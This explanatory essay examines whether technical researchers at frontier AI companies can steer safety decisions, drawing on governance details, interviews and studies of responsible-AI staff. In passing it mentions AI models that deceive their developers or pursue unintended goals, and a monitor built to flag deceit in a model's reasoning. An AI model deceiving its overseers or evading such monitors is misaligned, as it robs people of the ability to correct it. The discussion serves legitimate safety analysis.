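# Can technical researchers inside frontier AI companies steer safety decisions?

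## How frontier AI companies make safety decisions

Frontier AI companies, often called labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. These abilities also create risks. A model may help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or it may pursue goals its developers never gave it. Many machine-learning researchers have joined these companies hoping to make the technology safer from the inside. How reasonable that hope is depends a good deal on how the companies make decisions and who has a say in them.

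Technical researchers are among the staff whose main work is experiments, code or models, rather than management, policy or law. A safety decision is any choice that changes the risk from a company's models. Adding a filter to a chatbot and halting the training of a new model are both safety decisions, but different people make each one, and a researcher's chance of affecting each also differs.

### Kinds of safety decision

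Technical staff have the most control over what they research. Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model and why. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said that DeepMind's safety researchers have quite a lot of autonomy over their agenda. If they expect a problem to become serious in six or twelve months, they can start on it before anyone else considers it urgent.

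Experiments need computing power, though, and every other team wants it too, so someone more senior has to divide it. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling very capable future systems, and promised to spend 20 per cent of its computing power on safety research. Within a year the company had dissolved the team and both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, as the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson recalls in a piece that ran as Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

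Companies also decide which safeguards a model gets. Anthropic filters biology questions very strictly because a capable model could help someone make a biological weapon. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offers this filtering and a delay to a model named Mythos as proof of good faith. Mowshowitz accepts that such choices cost the company a lot.

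A larger decision is whether to release a model at all. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of building a model, for its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that the company would extend it if safety progress by January fell short. He called six weeks substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

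Companies also decide what to promise governments and what to ask of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and he calls for laws that would slow the whole industry. Yet Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill that would have made it hard to force a halt. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin objected that under the bill only the Commerce Secretary could seek to stop a training run, before a single federal court, and that any order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

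Decisions about whether to train, release or pause, or whether to bind the company to a rule, are strategic because they set its direction. Beth Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, doubts that most researchers have the skills to influence these decisions. A researcher may be free to choose next month's experiments but have no say in whether the company builds its next model.

### Who has the right to decide

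Formal authority is the recognised right to make or block a decision. Informal influence is the ability to change a decision that someone else has the right to make. For example, an engineer who persuades a vice-president to use their formal authority to postpone a launch has used informal influence.

People with formal authority can fail to make a decision last if they lack influence inside the company. In November 2023, OpenAI's board exercised its right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it had too little internal support, and he was back within days. Fortune (2026) describes a paper arguing that the directors harmed investors and also undermined the mission they were there to protect.

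OpenAI has since changed its structure, becoming a public benefit corporation in October 2025. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit that used to run OpenAI, now named the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee holds a veto, according to Fortune. Altman still runs the company but formally answers to the directors, so a researcher who wants to stop something over his objection would need to reach them.

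Anthropic had to set out its own arrangements in detail before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Dario Amodei is chief executive. His sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. As Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five independent trustees, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders control a separate special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, so public investors cannot outvote them even if they all agree. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, and a majority of the seven settles it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*

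The trust has already used its powers. Directors it appointed became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted by the business-ethics professor Ewan Kingston. But the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out; it can only change who sits on the board and leave that decision to the directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (TheZvi) also reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees vote on certain special matters through their own class of shares, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Technical staff at Anthropic therefore have a little formal authority, but it comes from their charitable pledges rather than their knowledge of AI safety.

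Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's seven founders, is an interpretability researcher and gave Nanda an early job there. So a technical person can hold formal power at Anthropic, but Olah has it because he helped start the company, and someone joining now can't gain it that way.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Neither made his career in AI research, so they have to rely on what others tell them when they judge whether a model is dangerous.

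An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its written rules for matching safeguards to what its models can do, provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff could notify this officer anonymously if they thought the company was breaking the rules. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) describes wider reporting channels for staff and, from April, new powers for the trust, which may request outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The rewrite also dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Critics raised this change with Amodei in the exchange that TheZvi covers. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. Without those commitments, decisions depend more on the judgement of the people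 in charge and less on a rule written in advance, so access to those people matters more.

Google DeepMind has a more ordinary chain of command, in which its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to the parent company, Google. Nanda names Anca Dragan and his own manager, Rohin Shah, among DeepMind's safety leaders. He told 80,000 Hours that Shah has been very influential in moving DeepMind in safer directions, largely because decision-makers trust Shah's advice.

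### How a decision moves through a large company

Nanda thinks that treating an organisation of more than about 1,000 people as one mind with one goal leads to wrong predictions. An example is assuming that Anthropic or Google either cares about safety or does not, and that its decisions follow from that. Anthropic and DeepMind are both well past that size. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to TheZvi, and DeepMind has about 4,000.

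Everyone in a small start-up can know roughly what is going on, but this isn't possible in a large company, so its leaders delegate particular decisions to many different people. Others have the job of protecting some interest of the company, and speak up when a proposal threatens it. For example, if a safety team wants to change the code that runs a model for customers, engineers on other teams that rely on the code have to check whether the change will break their work. They may resist it simply because checking takes time, whatever they think about safety.

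The people who make decisions are busy and rely on advisers, or on subordinates who make part of the decision for them. Lower-level staff settle minor questions. Questions that are important or contentious enough go to increasingly senior managers until they reach someone able to settle them. A researcher who wants to change the outcome therefore has to know who is currently handling the question. An argument that would persuade the chief executive won't help if an engineering manager three levels down will decide.

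Nanda's more surprising claim is that companies are "not efficient markets internally". In the stock market, an ordinary investor has little reason to hunt for bargains, because professionals have probably found them already. Nanda once reasoned similarly that someone at the company was surely already taking any safety measure that would make it money, and that nobody would allow the others, so a safety team could change very little.

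Nanda now thinks this was badly wrong. Even in finance, experts sometimes spot what everyone else has missed, and safety researchers can do the same in their own field. More importantly, financial markets contain many people whose whole job is to find mispriced assets, while companies generally employ nobody to look across the entire organisation for useful things left undone. Machine-learning engineers also tend, out of habit, to fix the problems they can see today and distrust predictions about future ones, which Nanda considers reasonable in many settings but risky for safety problems that are subtle and slow to fix. As a result, he says, many measures that no one would mind, and some that colleagues would welcome, will happen very late or never unless a safety team takes them on.

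Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, objected that if a safety measure makes a product better, the company will eventually want it with or without a particular researcher. Nanda answered that once a problem is urgent, engineers use the quickest proven fix, usually more training data aimed at the fault. This often works, but he does not expect it to work against a model that deceives its developers. A better method will be available only if somebody developed it before the emergency.

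This is one insider's view, and Nanda leads a safety team, which gives him some reason to believe that safety teams matter. He also presented his account of delegation as a lesson about large organisations in general, not DeepMind in particular. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it explains how good safety work can go undone in a company where no one opposes it.

It explains much less about strategic decisions, where people do have reasons to object. In TheZvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI faster, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Someone proposing a long pause is opposing that plan, and pointing out an overlooked opportunity will not be enough. Commercial pressure does not decide every case, however. Eleven days after going public, Anthropic delayed its next model, and WPXI reported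 that its shares rose by almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement.

### How many people work on safety

The companies do not publish figures for their safety staff. The best estimate covering several of them comes from a Bloomberg column of 18 March 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Olson asked Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, to count the people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The firm found 373, out of an estimated workforce of more than 11,000, or roughly 3 per cent.

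Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It included temporary research fellows and people who had joined programs that pay outsiders to find faults, which would raise the count. It also probably missed staff whose profiles give little detail about their work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the figures were too low, but declined to provide better ones. According to the article in Mint, Anthropic said that the estimate of 119 for its own safety staff "materially understates" the number because all its main teams do safety work.

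For Anthropic at least, the March figure is now out of date. By the end of November, the company had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Adding both groups to Glass.ai's 119 gives roughly 250 people, or about 5 per cent of the September workforce. This total is crude because it combines a disputed outside estimate with the company's own account of its transfers, and leaves out anyone Anthropic hired for safety work in between.

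Headcount is also a weak guide to influence. Olson notes that one person was the main author of Anthropic's "Constitution", the 84-page document of moral guidelines for its model Claude. She takes this as a sign of how little the company spends on such things, and she may be right, but it also means that one employee largely wrote the principles Anthropic uses to guide how Claude treats everyone who talks to it.

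## The claim that researchers lack the skills to influence those decisions

In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in February 2025 and published in June, Rob Wiblin asked Beth Barnes how things had gone for the many people who had joined AI companies to change their colleagues' beliefs and make the culture more cautious. Barnes said the track record "looks pretty bad", because a lot of people had tried, given up and left. She thought it had probably gone fairly well for some, but that they were very much in the minority.

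She thought someone might do some good inside a company if their real strength is "institutional politicking" and they plan to spend most of their working time on it. The same goes for someone who puts safety measures into the company's working systems, or who has the nerve to blow the whistle if the company misleads regulators. She objected to a vaguer plan she often hears, which is to be there and influence things in a good direction. She pictures the typical person who says this as an introverted, technical person who spends about eight hours a day writing code.

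Barnes put the point in terms of comparative advantage, meaning the work a person does best relative to the other things they could be doing. A researcher may argue a case well and still be more useful doing technical work. She claimed that politics is a specialism and that most researchers have chosen a different one, not strictly that they are bad at it. Even about people who are very good at politics, she said only that "maybe" they could do better.

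Wiblin put a fuller version of the claim to Neel Nanda that July, in another interview for 80,000 Hours. He said that people who want to influence management decisions have to specialise to some extent in speaking to everyone involved and building a consensus. Machine-learning researchers, he said, spend most of their time on research and may not be strong at internal politics.

Wiblin attributed all this to Barnes, but he had changed it. She had been answering a question about colleagues' beliefs and company culture, while he asked Nanda about strategic and safety decisions. The emphasis on consensus is mostly Wiblin's. He also left out Barnes's two other reasons for joining, so Nanda was replying to a more pessimistic view of working inside a company than Barnes holds.

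Neither offered figures. Barnes once worked at OpenAI and now runs METR, which needs the same kind of people as the labs. She told Wiblin that a shortage of talent had kept METR from pressing the companies harder.

### The steps of the argument

Taken together, the two interviews contain an argument with three premises:

1. Strategic decisions come from agreement among many people.
2. Winning that agreement takes special skills and most of a person's working time.
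3. Most machine-learning researchers lack the skills or the time.

If all this is true, researchers will seldom change strategic decisions, and they should join a lab for some other reason or work elsewhere.

Researchers may not need wide agreement to influence strategy, even if they need it to change a product. A new filter may need the consent of every team whose code it touches, but a handful of people decide whether to launch a model. Rohin Shah, who heads the Google DeepMind team that works on the safety of very advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that his team's role is advisory. If he thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan. If she agrees, she recommends against the launch to the next person up. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can overrule them all. Shah therefore has to convince Dragan, and she has to convince the person above her, but neither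 has to persuade a large group.

Company leaders still can't ignore their staff, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Sam Altman. A chief executive who scrapped a profitable model against most employees' wishes might face similar resistance. Wide agreement therefore matters even when one person decides, though perhaps more for keeping a decision in place than for reaching it.

The skills, which people call organisational or political, are not very mysterious. They consist of finding out who decides, building agreement among those people, timing a proposal and trading favours. When Barnes explained why METR had not yet got the access to models that it wanted, she described a "standard lab politicking playbook" of making a request very clear, pushing it up the chain of command and collecting support from several people until it happens. METR had so far mostly just asked nicely, and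 she expected much better access once it had people free to push.

Much of that is persistence and project management, and METR lacked the staff to do it. Amodei has since promised outside evaluators access close to what Barnes wanted, although other pressures on Anthropic may have mattered more than METR's persistence.

Shah puts more weight on evidence than on political skill. Asked why he doesn't work on slowing AI down instead, he said that by far the biggest obstacle to a global pause is that people don't agree that AI is going to take over the world. He thinks good scientific evidence, pointing either way, would do the most to settle that disagreement. He borrows a distinction from the blogger Scott Alexander between ways of winning an argument that work equally well for true and false conclusions, such as clever rhetoric, and ways that work better for true ones, such as a careful experiment.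 On this view, researchers can persuade people by running good experiments, so they need less political skill.

Barnes's interview contains two reasons to doubt this. When she was at OpenAI, many people there would admit, if asked the right series of questions, to a 10 or 20 per cent chance that what they were building would kill all humans. They kept building it, and she felt that the number "just wasn't really connecting". She also worries that evidence of a model pursuing the wrong goals could be too ambiguous to make anyone change course, because a lab could attribute a bad result to noise and train away the behaviour that people had noticed. If so, someone has to keep pressing the case after the experiment ends, which again takes skill and many hours.

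There is little dispute that influencing these decisions takes a lot of time. Nanda thinks a respected technical adviser can sway decisions without playing politics in the usual sense, but he says the adviser still has to understand how the bureaucracy works and spend many hours not doing research.

Nanda's career suggests that researchers can learn the skills needed to influence safety decisions. He joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher. A few months later, the head of the interpretability team stepped down and Nanda took over, with no management experience, according to Wiblin. He wasn't sure he would be good at it. By mid-2025 he was leading about eight people and had supervised roughly 50 junior researchers. Barnes similarly thinks people learn leadership fastest by leading something.

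Nanda's example has limits, though. He attributes his success mostly to luck, and he enjoys managing people, which he says many researchers do only grudgingly. He also needed someone else's job to become vacant. And managing eight people who share their manager's goals is easier than persuading a product executive who doesn't. Learning to persuade executives takes years, which may leave a researcher too little time for research.

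### Lack of skill, lack of time and lack of power

If Barnes is right that most people who tried to influence a lab gave up, they may have lacked the skill to persuade anyone or the time to try properly. They may also have lacked power, meaning that nobody in their position could have changed the decision, however well they went about it. These explanations are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences.

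If researchers mainly lack skill, those who are better with people should change noticeably more decisions than colleagues with the same rank and free time, and coaching should help. If they mainly lack time, a capable researcher who gives up half their experiments should soon gain influence without becoming more persuasive. If they mainly lack power, neither coaching nor free time should make much difference to decisions that cost the company a great deal, and even skilled senior staff should lose those arguments. In that case, a veto, a board seat or a change in the law would help more.

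The departures that Barnes mentions fit all three explanations. A researcher who left in frustration after two years may have argued badly, had little time to argue, or argued well with someone who had already decided. Without knowing which, it is hard to say whether the next researcher should learn to negotiate better or stop trying to influence these decisions.

Researchers may also misjudge how much influence they have. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter suspects that almost everyone believes they influence other people more than other people influence them. That can't be true of everyone, since any influence one person exerts is influence someone else receives. A few people could still have a great deal of influence, so this does not show that any particular researcher will fail. But the commenter also suggests that people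 underestimate how much money, power and prestige will alter their judgement. Some researchers may have stopped pushing for change because they came to share the company's view, and they would not appear among those who gave up and left.

Barnes's wider account of the labs suggests that researchers there lack power. She told Wiblin that the labs employ many good people who behave reasonably given the pressures on them, but that the overall result is still extremely irresponsible. She attributed this partly to poor coordination between companies and partly to people being bad at taking small probabilities seriously. A persuasive colleague might get people to take those probabilities more seriously. But if a lab is taking a risk because it expects its rivals to take the same one, persuading people inside that lab doesn't remove that reason.

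On the other hand, Brookings' *Researchers united* points out that AI researchers have unusual influence over their employers because people with the right doctorates are scarce, take years to train and are in very high demand. Researchers may also change their minds more readily than their leaders, since they hear more criticism and have less pride at stake.

This is a fair objection to any claim that nobody below the board has power. But the influence depends on how badly the company would miss the people who might leave, so mainly large groups and a few star employees have it. Safety specialists are a small minority of the staff, and one who threatened to resign over a training run would have little influence unless many of the engineers who build the models felt the same way.

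### Giving a researcher a negotiator

One way to separate these explanations is to imagine a researcher who has a superb negotiator as a full-time partner. The partner knows everyone in the company, has time for every meeting and understands the research well enough to explain it. This gives the researcher ample skill and time but no additional authority. If a sound proposal still fails, the likely reason is lack of power.

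Suppose the researcher has built a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of deceit, and wants the company to run it on a product. The partner could help a great deal by finding out what worries each team that has to check the monitor and persuading the teams one at a time. But Shah warns that a product such as Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and that safety steps that make users wait for an answer are often non-starters. Persuasion can't make a slow monitor faster, so the researcher has to do that.

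It would be harder to get a launch postponed by a month so that the safety team could finish its tests. The partner can bring the request to Dragan or her equivalent early, with allies supporting it. Shah says his team can push back somewhat when it needs more time for testing, but not indefinitely, because launch schedules matter a great deal to a company. A negotiator might win three extra weeks instead of one, but someone else would still decide, and each week of delay would give that person a stronger reason to refuse.

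If the researcher thinks the company should not train its next model at all, the partner's task at Anthropic would be to argue against the business plan itself, with leaders who expect their rivals to continue regardless. Good timing could matter if the leaders were undecided. For example, advice from staff may have played some part in Anthropic's decision to delay its next model. But if the leaders have made up their minds, the partner can offer them little that they would value as much as their competitive position.

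So lack of skill and time could explain much of why useful safety measures go unused, but little of why labs keep training more capable models. Wiblin applied the claim to strategic decisions, where political skill seems to help least. Barnes's original version is more convincing because it was about people who hoped to change a company simply by working there, and they may well have lacked skill, time and power.

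The thought experiment holds the researcher's authority fixed, but that authority may change over several years. A researcher who gives good advice and is easy to work with may be promoted and then have power as well as skill.

### Researchers who run things

Some researchers plainly have power. Dario Amodei was a researcher before he ran Anthropic, and Christopher Olah still is one. Technical people have built some of the most valuable companies in the world, so it would be odd to insist that they lack institutional skills.

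But both men are founders, who never had to work their way up, and people who start successful companies are probably unusually good at persuading others. Their careers show that scientific training doesn't rule out political skill, but they are a poor guide to the prospects of someone who joins Anthropic when it already has 5,300 employees.

Dragan's career is a better test. She started as DeepMind's head of safety and now co-leads post-training for Gemini, the stage after initial training when developers shape how a model behaves. Shah says this gives her significant influence and power. So a safety specialist can gain authority over a major product without having founded the company. But head of safety is much more senior than the positions in which most researchers start, and she presumably now has many responsibilities besides safety.

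A researcher who rises this far also usually stops spending the day on experiments and code, and so leaves the group that Barnes and Wiblin were talking about. Amodei's career is good evidence that researchers can become powerful, but not that they can have much say over a lab's strategy while still working mainly as researchers.

### Dividing the work

Nanda accepted that there was "definitely some truth" in the claim as Wiblin put it. He also meets people who think that if they care about safety and join a lab, good things will follow. He thinks joining on that basis is probably better than nothing, but that they would do much better with a plan. His main objection is that a researcher can do without political skill if somebody else on the same side has it.

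According to Nanda, the vast majority of people who make a difference to safety at DeepMind are neither skilled at navigating the organisation nor widely respected as advisers. A few senior people, such as Shah and Dragan, deal with the rest of the company, and the others give them what they need to make their case. They might invent a technique, show that it works, make it cheaper or check that it has no serious side effects. They can also write the code, since a decision-maker will more readily accept finished code than assign engineers to a promising idea. Nanda says this work takes more time, in some senses, than dealing with the organisation, so one good advocate can use the work of many researchers.

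Dividing the work like this makes sense if senior leaders are short of time. A vice-president will mostly be annoyed if nine researchers each spend a few hours a week trying to build a relationship with them. If one researcher does it properly, the vice-president gets to know one person whose judgement has proved sound, and the other eight can focus on research. DeepMind's safety team divides the work further, with a small group of engineers whose whole job is to speed up everyone else's experiments. Nanda says that a good engineer can have a big impact there while knowing almost nothing about machine learning.

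Shah's hiring needs are consistent with this. According to Wiblin's summary, the main difficulty for Shah's team is now getting obvious, useful measures to work inside a complicated organisation, rather than working out the ideal approach. When Wiblin asked which skills were hardest to find, Shah talked about software engineering and getting things done, and did not mention negotiation. That may be because he and Dragan already do the negotiating.

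Barnes could accept much of this. She thinks it's worthwhile for a few people who really care about safety to work at each lab and put basic measures in place, and those are the people Nanda has in mind. They also agree that just being there achieves little. They disagree more about how many such researchers a lab can use, and whether the rest would do better work outside the labs.

The arrangement depends heavily on a few people like Shah. At a lab whose leaders care less about safety, researchers may have nobody like that to pass the evidence to. Nanda thinks that certain kinds of people can still have a big impact at such a lab but that many largely won't, and the first quality he looks for is experience of navigating organisations effectively. Political skill is therefore essential there, though most of his own team can do without it.

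A researcher also has to convince the advocate before the advocate will convince anyone else. Shah has built a career on working on the risk that advanced AI will turn out to have catastrophically wrong goals, but he considers that outcome unlikely. Someone on his team who was much more alarmed would need to change his mind first, or find another way to reach the people who make the decisions.

Nanda's examples are also nearly all techniques, tests and code. A researcher who wants the company to adopt a new monitor can give Shah one that works, but a researcher who wants it to cancel the next training run can only give him evidence of danger, which Shah doesn't really expect anyone to find.

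## What studies of technical and ethics staff have found

For several years, academics have asked employees what happens when they try to make their company's AI fairer, safer or easier to explain, work the industry calls responsible AI. Many of these employees are experts with no authority to block a product. Their experience can help show whether such experts mainly lack skill, time or power.

Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed much of this research in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (August 2026). They began with 45 papers they already knew, then searched academic databases and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept only studies of people working in industry, usually based on interviews, surveys or workshops, which left 161 papers from 2019 to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two included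 controlled experiments. The review therefore mostly records what staff think is holding them back. Staff often reported both unhelpful executives and gaps in their own knowledge, though they may be slower to notice the gaps.

More than 120 of the papers describe staff who lacked knowledge or training, and more than 120 describe companies that gave the work low priority. At least half of the papers must therefore report both problems.

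The missing knowledge was often technical. Many people who wanted to test a model for bias did not understand how the measures of bias differ, and some ran every measure in the toolkit and used whichever results made the model look fair. Others understood the results but could not explain them to managers or lawyers. This difficulty with explaining is closer to what Barnes had in mind, though explaining a result clearly is only a small part of institutional politics. Safety researchers at a frontier AI company are probably much less likely to misunderstand the measures they use.

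Staff were also short of time, because product teams set the deadlines and budgets and often left room for only a superficial check. Leaders tended to resist work that would cost money or delay a launch. In these cases staff lacked time because someone with more authority had decided not to give them more, so lack of time is hard to separate from lack of power in practice.

Deng and colleagues also collected the arguments that staff use to win support. Some make the work easier to do. Others appeal to long-term profit and reputation, to what customers want, or to present and future regulation. Appeals to regulation work particularly well in companies with strong legal and compliance departments. Appeals to profit are common, but according to several of the papers, they tend to produce public relations rather than real changes. Apart from making the work easier, all these arguments rely on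 the power of people outside the company, such as customers and regulators, to cost it money.

The review does describe progress since 2023. More companies have created specialist jobs, regular testing procedures and oversight committees, so staff no longer have to argue every case from scratch. But a committee may have no authority either. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science, eight of whose organisations had a board to review algorithms. Three of the eight boards could not make decisions, including the only one in the technology sector. Both boards in finance had to approve models by consensus, and certain employees served on them as part of their jobs. Eight boards is a tiny sample, but financial companies evidently can operate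 while giving technical reviewers a veto. Finance's existing strict rules on managing model risk probably made this easier.

### Staff who had to win each argument themselves

Two older interview studies cover people without such authority in more detail. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, when responsible AI was still a new kind of job. Fourteen of them worked on it alone, and 11 volunteered on top of their official duties. Companies mostly acted after bad publicity or pressure from regulators. Some staff learned to use this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

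Several senior participants said that colleagues listened to their concerns because of their rank. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team had seen ethical problems but struggled to get managers and the team to talk, and said that more senior people made the decisions. Staff also relied heavily on personal relationships to spread information and settle disagreements. Rakova and colleagues later presented their early findings at a workshop, where several of the 13 discussion groups called for the power to stop an AI system without being overruled. Attendees had chosen to come because they cared about the subject, so their wish for more power is unsurprising, though they could have asked for training in persuasion instead.

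For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs", a term from research on people who try to change an institution from within. A company may publish principles and hire someone to apply them, but give that person no authority to require anything. The employee has to find allies and win support for each change separately.

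Some staff had become very good at persuading product teams. Dave, who worked in trust and safety (all names are pseudonyms), would find out who had the most influence on a team before presenting results, so that those people would be in the room. Kate learned each team's jargon and avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics", telling engineers instead that she was there to help them make a better product. Most engineers and product managers were friendly, and suggestions often had some effect if staff made them while a product was still being designed.

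As part of their jobs, the ethics workers used roughly the skills that Barnes described, and they come fairly close to the researcher with a full-time negotiator. They could get changes made, but they struggled when a change threatened a launch. Product managers controlled the money and the schedule. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. James, an intern at a company that made money by keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving a feature alone than by restricting it, and he never saw evidence that strong.

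Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships this work depended on. James had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues also contacted product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

The study fits the power explanation best, at least for launches. It does not rule out the others, because the researchers did not compare skilled and unskilled advocates. It may also overstate the problems. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and those who agreed to talk may have had more to complain about. But many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, and some of them may have had worse experiences.

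Persuading people one at a time also carries a personal risk. Companies judged staff by product measures such as revenue or user numbers, so someone who delayed a launch could harm their own career and their colleagues' prospects. Dave had started the ethics work at one company, but he left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch and thought he might have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. Participants said the pressure was often greater for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 became international news. If this risk drives out the people who are best at raising problems, a company's failure to keep them will look like a lack of skill among its staff.

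### What AI researchers expect companies to do

Those studies mostly concern product teams and fairness. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) comes closer to the strategic decisions of frontier AI companies. It draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, of whom seven worked at such companies and four had left one. The interviewers asked whether companies would release models that can do AI research or keep them for internal use. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep them and a fifth expected public release. The abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of all 25, for researchers who expected companies or governments to reserve more of these systems for themselves.

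The most common reasons were commercial. In 12 interviews, researchers said a company would withhold such a model to avoid helping its competitors. In 10, they said it could use its limited computing power more profitably on its own research. The main argument for release, also made in 10 interviews, was that companies need revenue and investors. Advice from safety staff was not a common reason on either side.

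That omission is suggestive, but Field and colleagues asked what companies would do, not who inside them would decide. The researchers may also have been wrong. Anthropic gave safety as its reason for pausing general releases in November 2026.

One researcher at a frontier company was impressed that its leaders openly discussed the danger of AI improving itself and encouraged staff to think about it. Many ethics workers found senior managers much less receptive. These workers did meet plenty of people who agreed with them, but that agreement often stopped mattering once a launch date was close, so leaders who are willing to discuss a risk may still decide to take it.

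### Getting senior managers to pay attention

Management researchers have studied a similar problem outside AI since the early 1990s. In *Selling Issues to Top Management*, Dutton and Ashford (1993) noted that many problems compete for senior managers' limited time and attention, so an important one may be overlooked. They called the effort to direct that attention "issue selling". It happens early in a decision, when an employee is trying to get a problem onto the agenda. A manager can "buy" an issue without accepting the employee's solution.

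Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997), in *Reading the wind*, studied when middle managers think it is worth raising an issue with top management. The managers most often mentioned top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture as signs of a good moment. Skill therefore includes judging when to speak. The finding also means that some employees will say nothing because they expect a refusal, and a study of people who did speak up will miss them.

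In a 2001 study, 42 middle managers at a nonprofit hospital described successful and failed attempts to win support for an issue, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*. The managers made a business case for the issue or linked it to an existing goal. They involved colleagues and superiors, and they thought about process, such as which formal channel to use and when to keep pushing. These descriptions are useful, but they come from one hospital and rely on the managers' memories. A manager may credit good timing for the success of a proposal that the chief executive had already decided to approve.

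University of Michigan's *Fostering social change at work takes more than money* (2019) describes two surveys and an experiment by David Mayer, Ashford and two colleagues. They tested more directly what kind of language helps employees get a manager to put time and money into a social issue, such as protecting the environment. In the first survey, of 141 working adults, people reported most success when they made a moral argument and tied it to the company's mission. In the second, of 88 pairs of employees and managers, the managers rated employees as most persuasive when they used the same combination. Moral language without the link to the mission was less persuasive, as was economic language.

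In the experiment, 170 adults imagined that they supervised staff at a manufacturer and that an employee had proposed a green technology. Contrary to the survey results, they found the economic argument more persuasive than the moral one. Mayer suggested that they may have answered as they thought managers should, with profit in mind. The surveys are closer to real working life, but they cannot show that the choice of words caused the success. Employees may use mission language more often at companies that take the mission seriously.

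If the survey result holds, staff at frontier AI companies have an advantage, because several of these companies say that safety is part of their purpose. A researcher there can present a safety measure as something the company has already promised. University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss* recommends choosing the right moment, finding allies, suggesting a solution, and presenting an issue as a positive opportunity rather than a response to a threat. A researcher can present a better monitor as an opportunity, but it is harder to present a halt to training that way when the whole reason for it is a threat. Ashford says that managers who use these tactics succeed more often than those who don't, though even the best do not always succeed.

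Experience also seems to help. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* follows staff at a high-tech manufacturer over six years as they tried to bring environmental concerns into the design of new manufacturing processes. They changed their approach as they learned what had worked, and the group gradually gained assets it could use. This supports the idea that people can learn the skill, but the group's position improved along with its experience, so it is hard to say which made the difference. The person they are trying to persuade also matters. *The Relational Dynamics of Issue-Selling*, a study of middle managers at six manufacturing companies, found that discontent could give people the energy to press an issue, particularly when both sides tried to see the other's point of view.

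These findings suggest that political skill is somewhat useful for getting a hearing and winning modest resources. None of these tests measured whether a well-chosen argument can make a company give up something central to its business.

### The night before the Challenger launch

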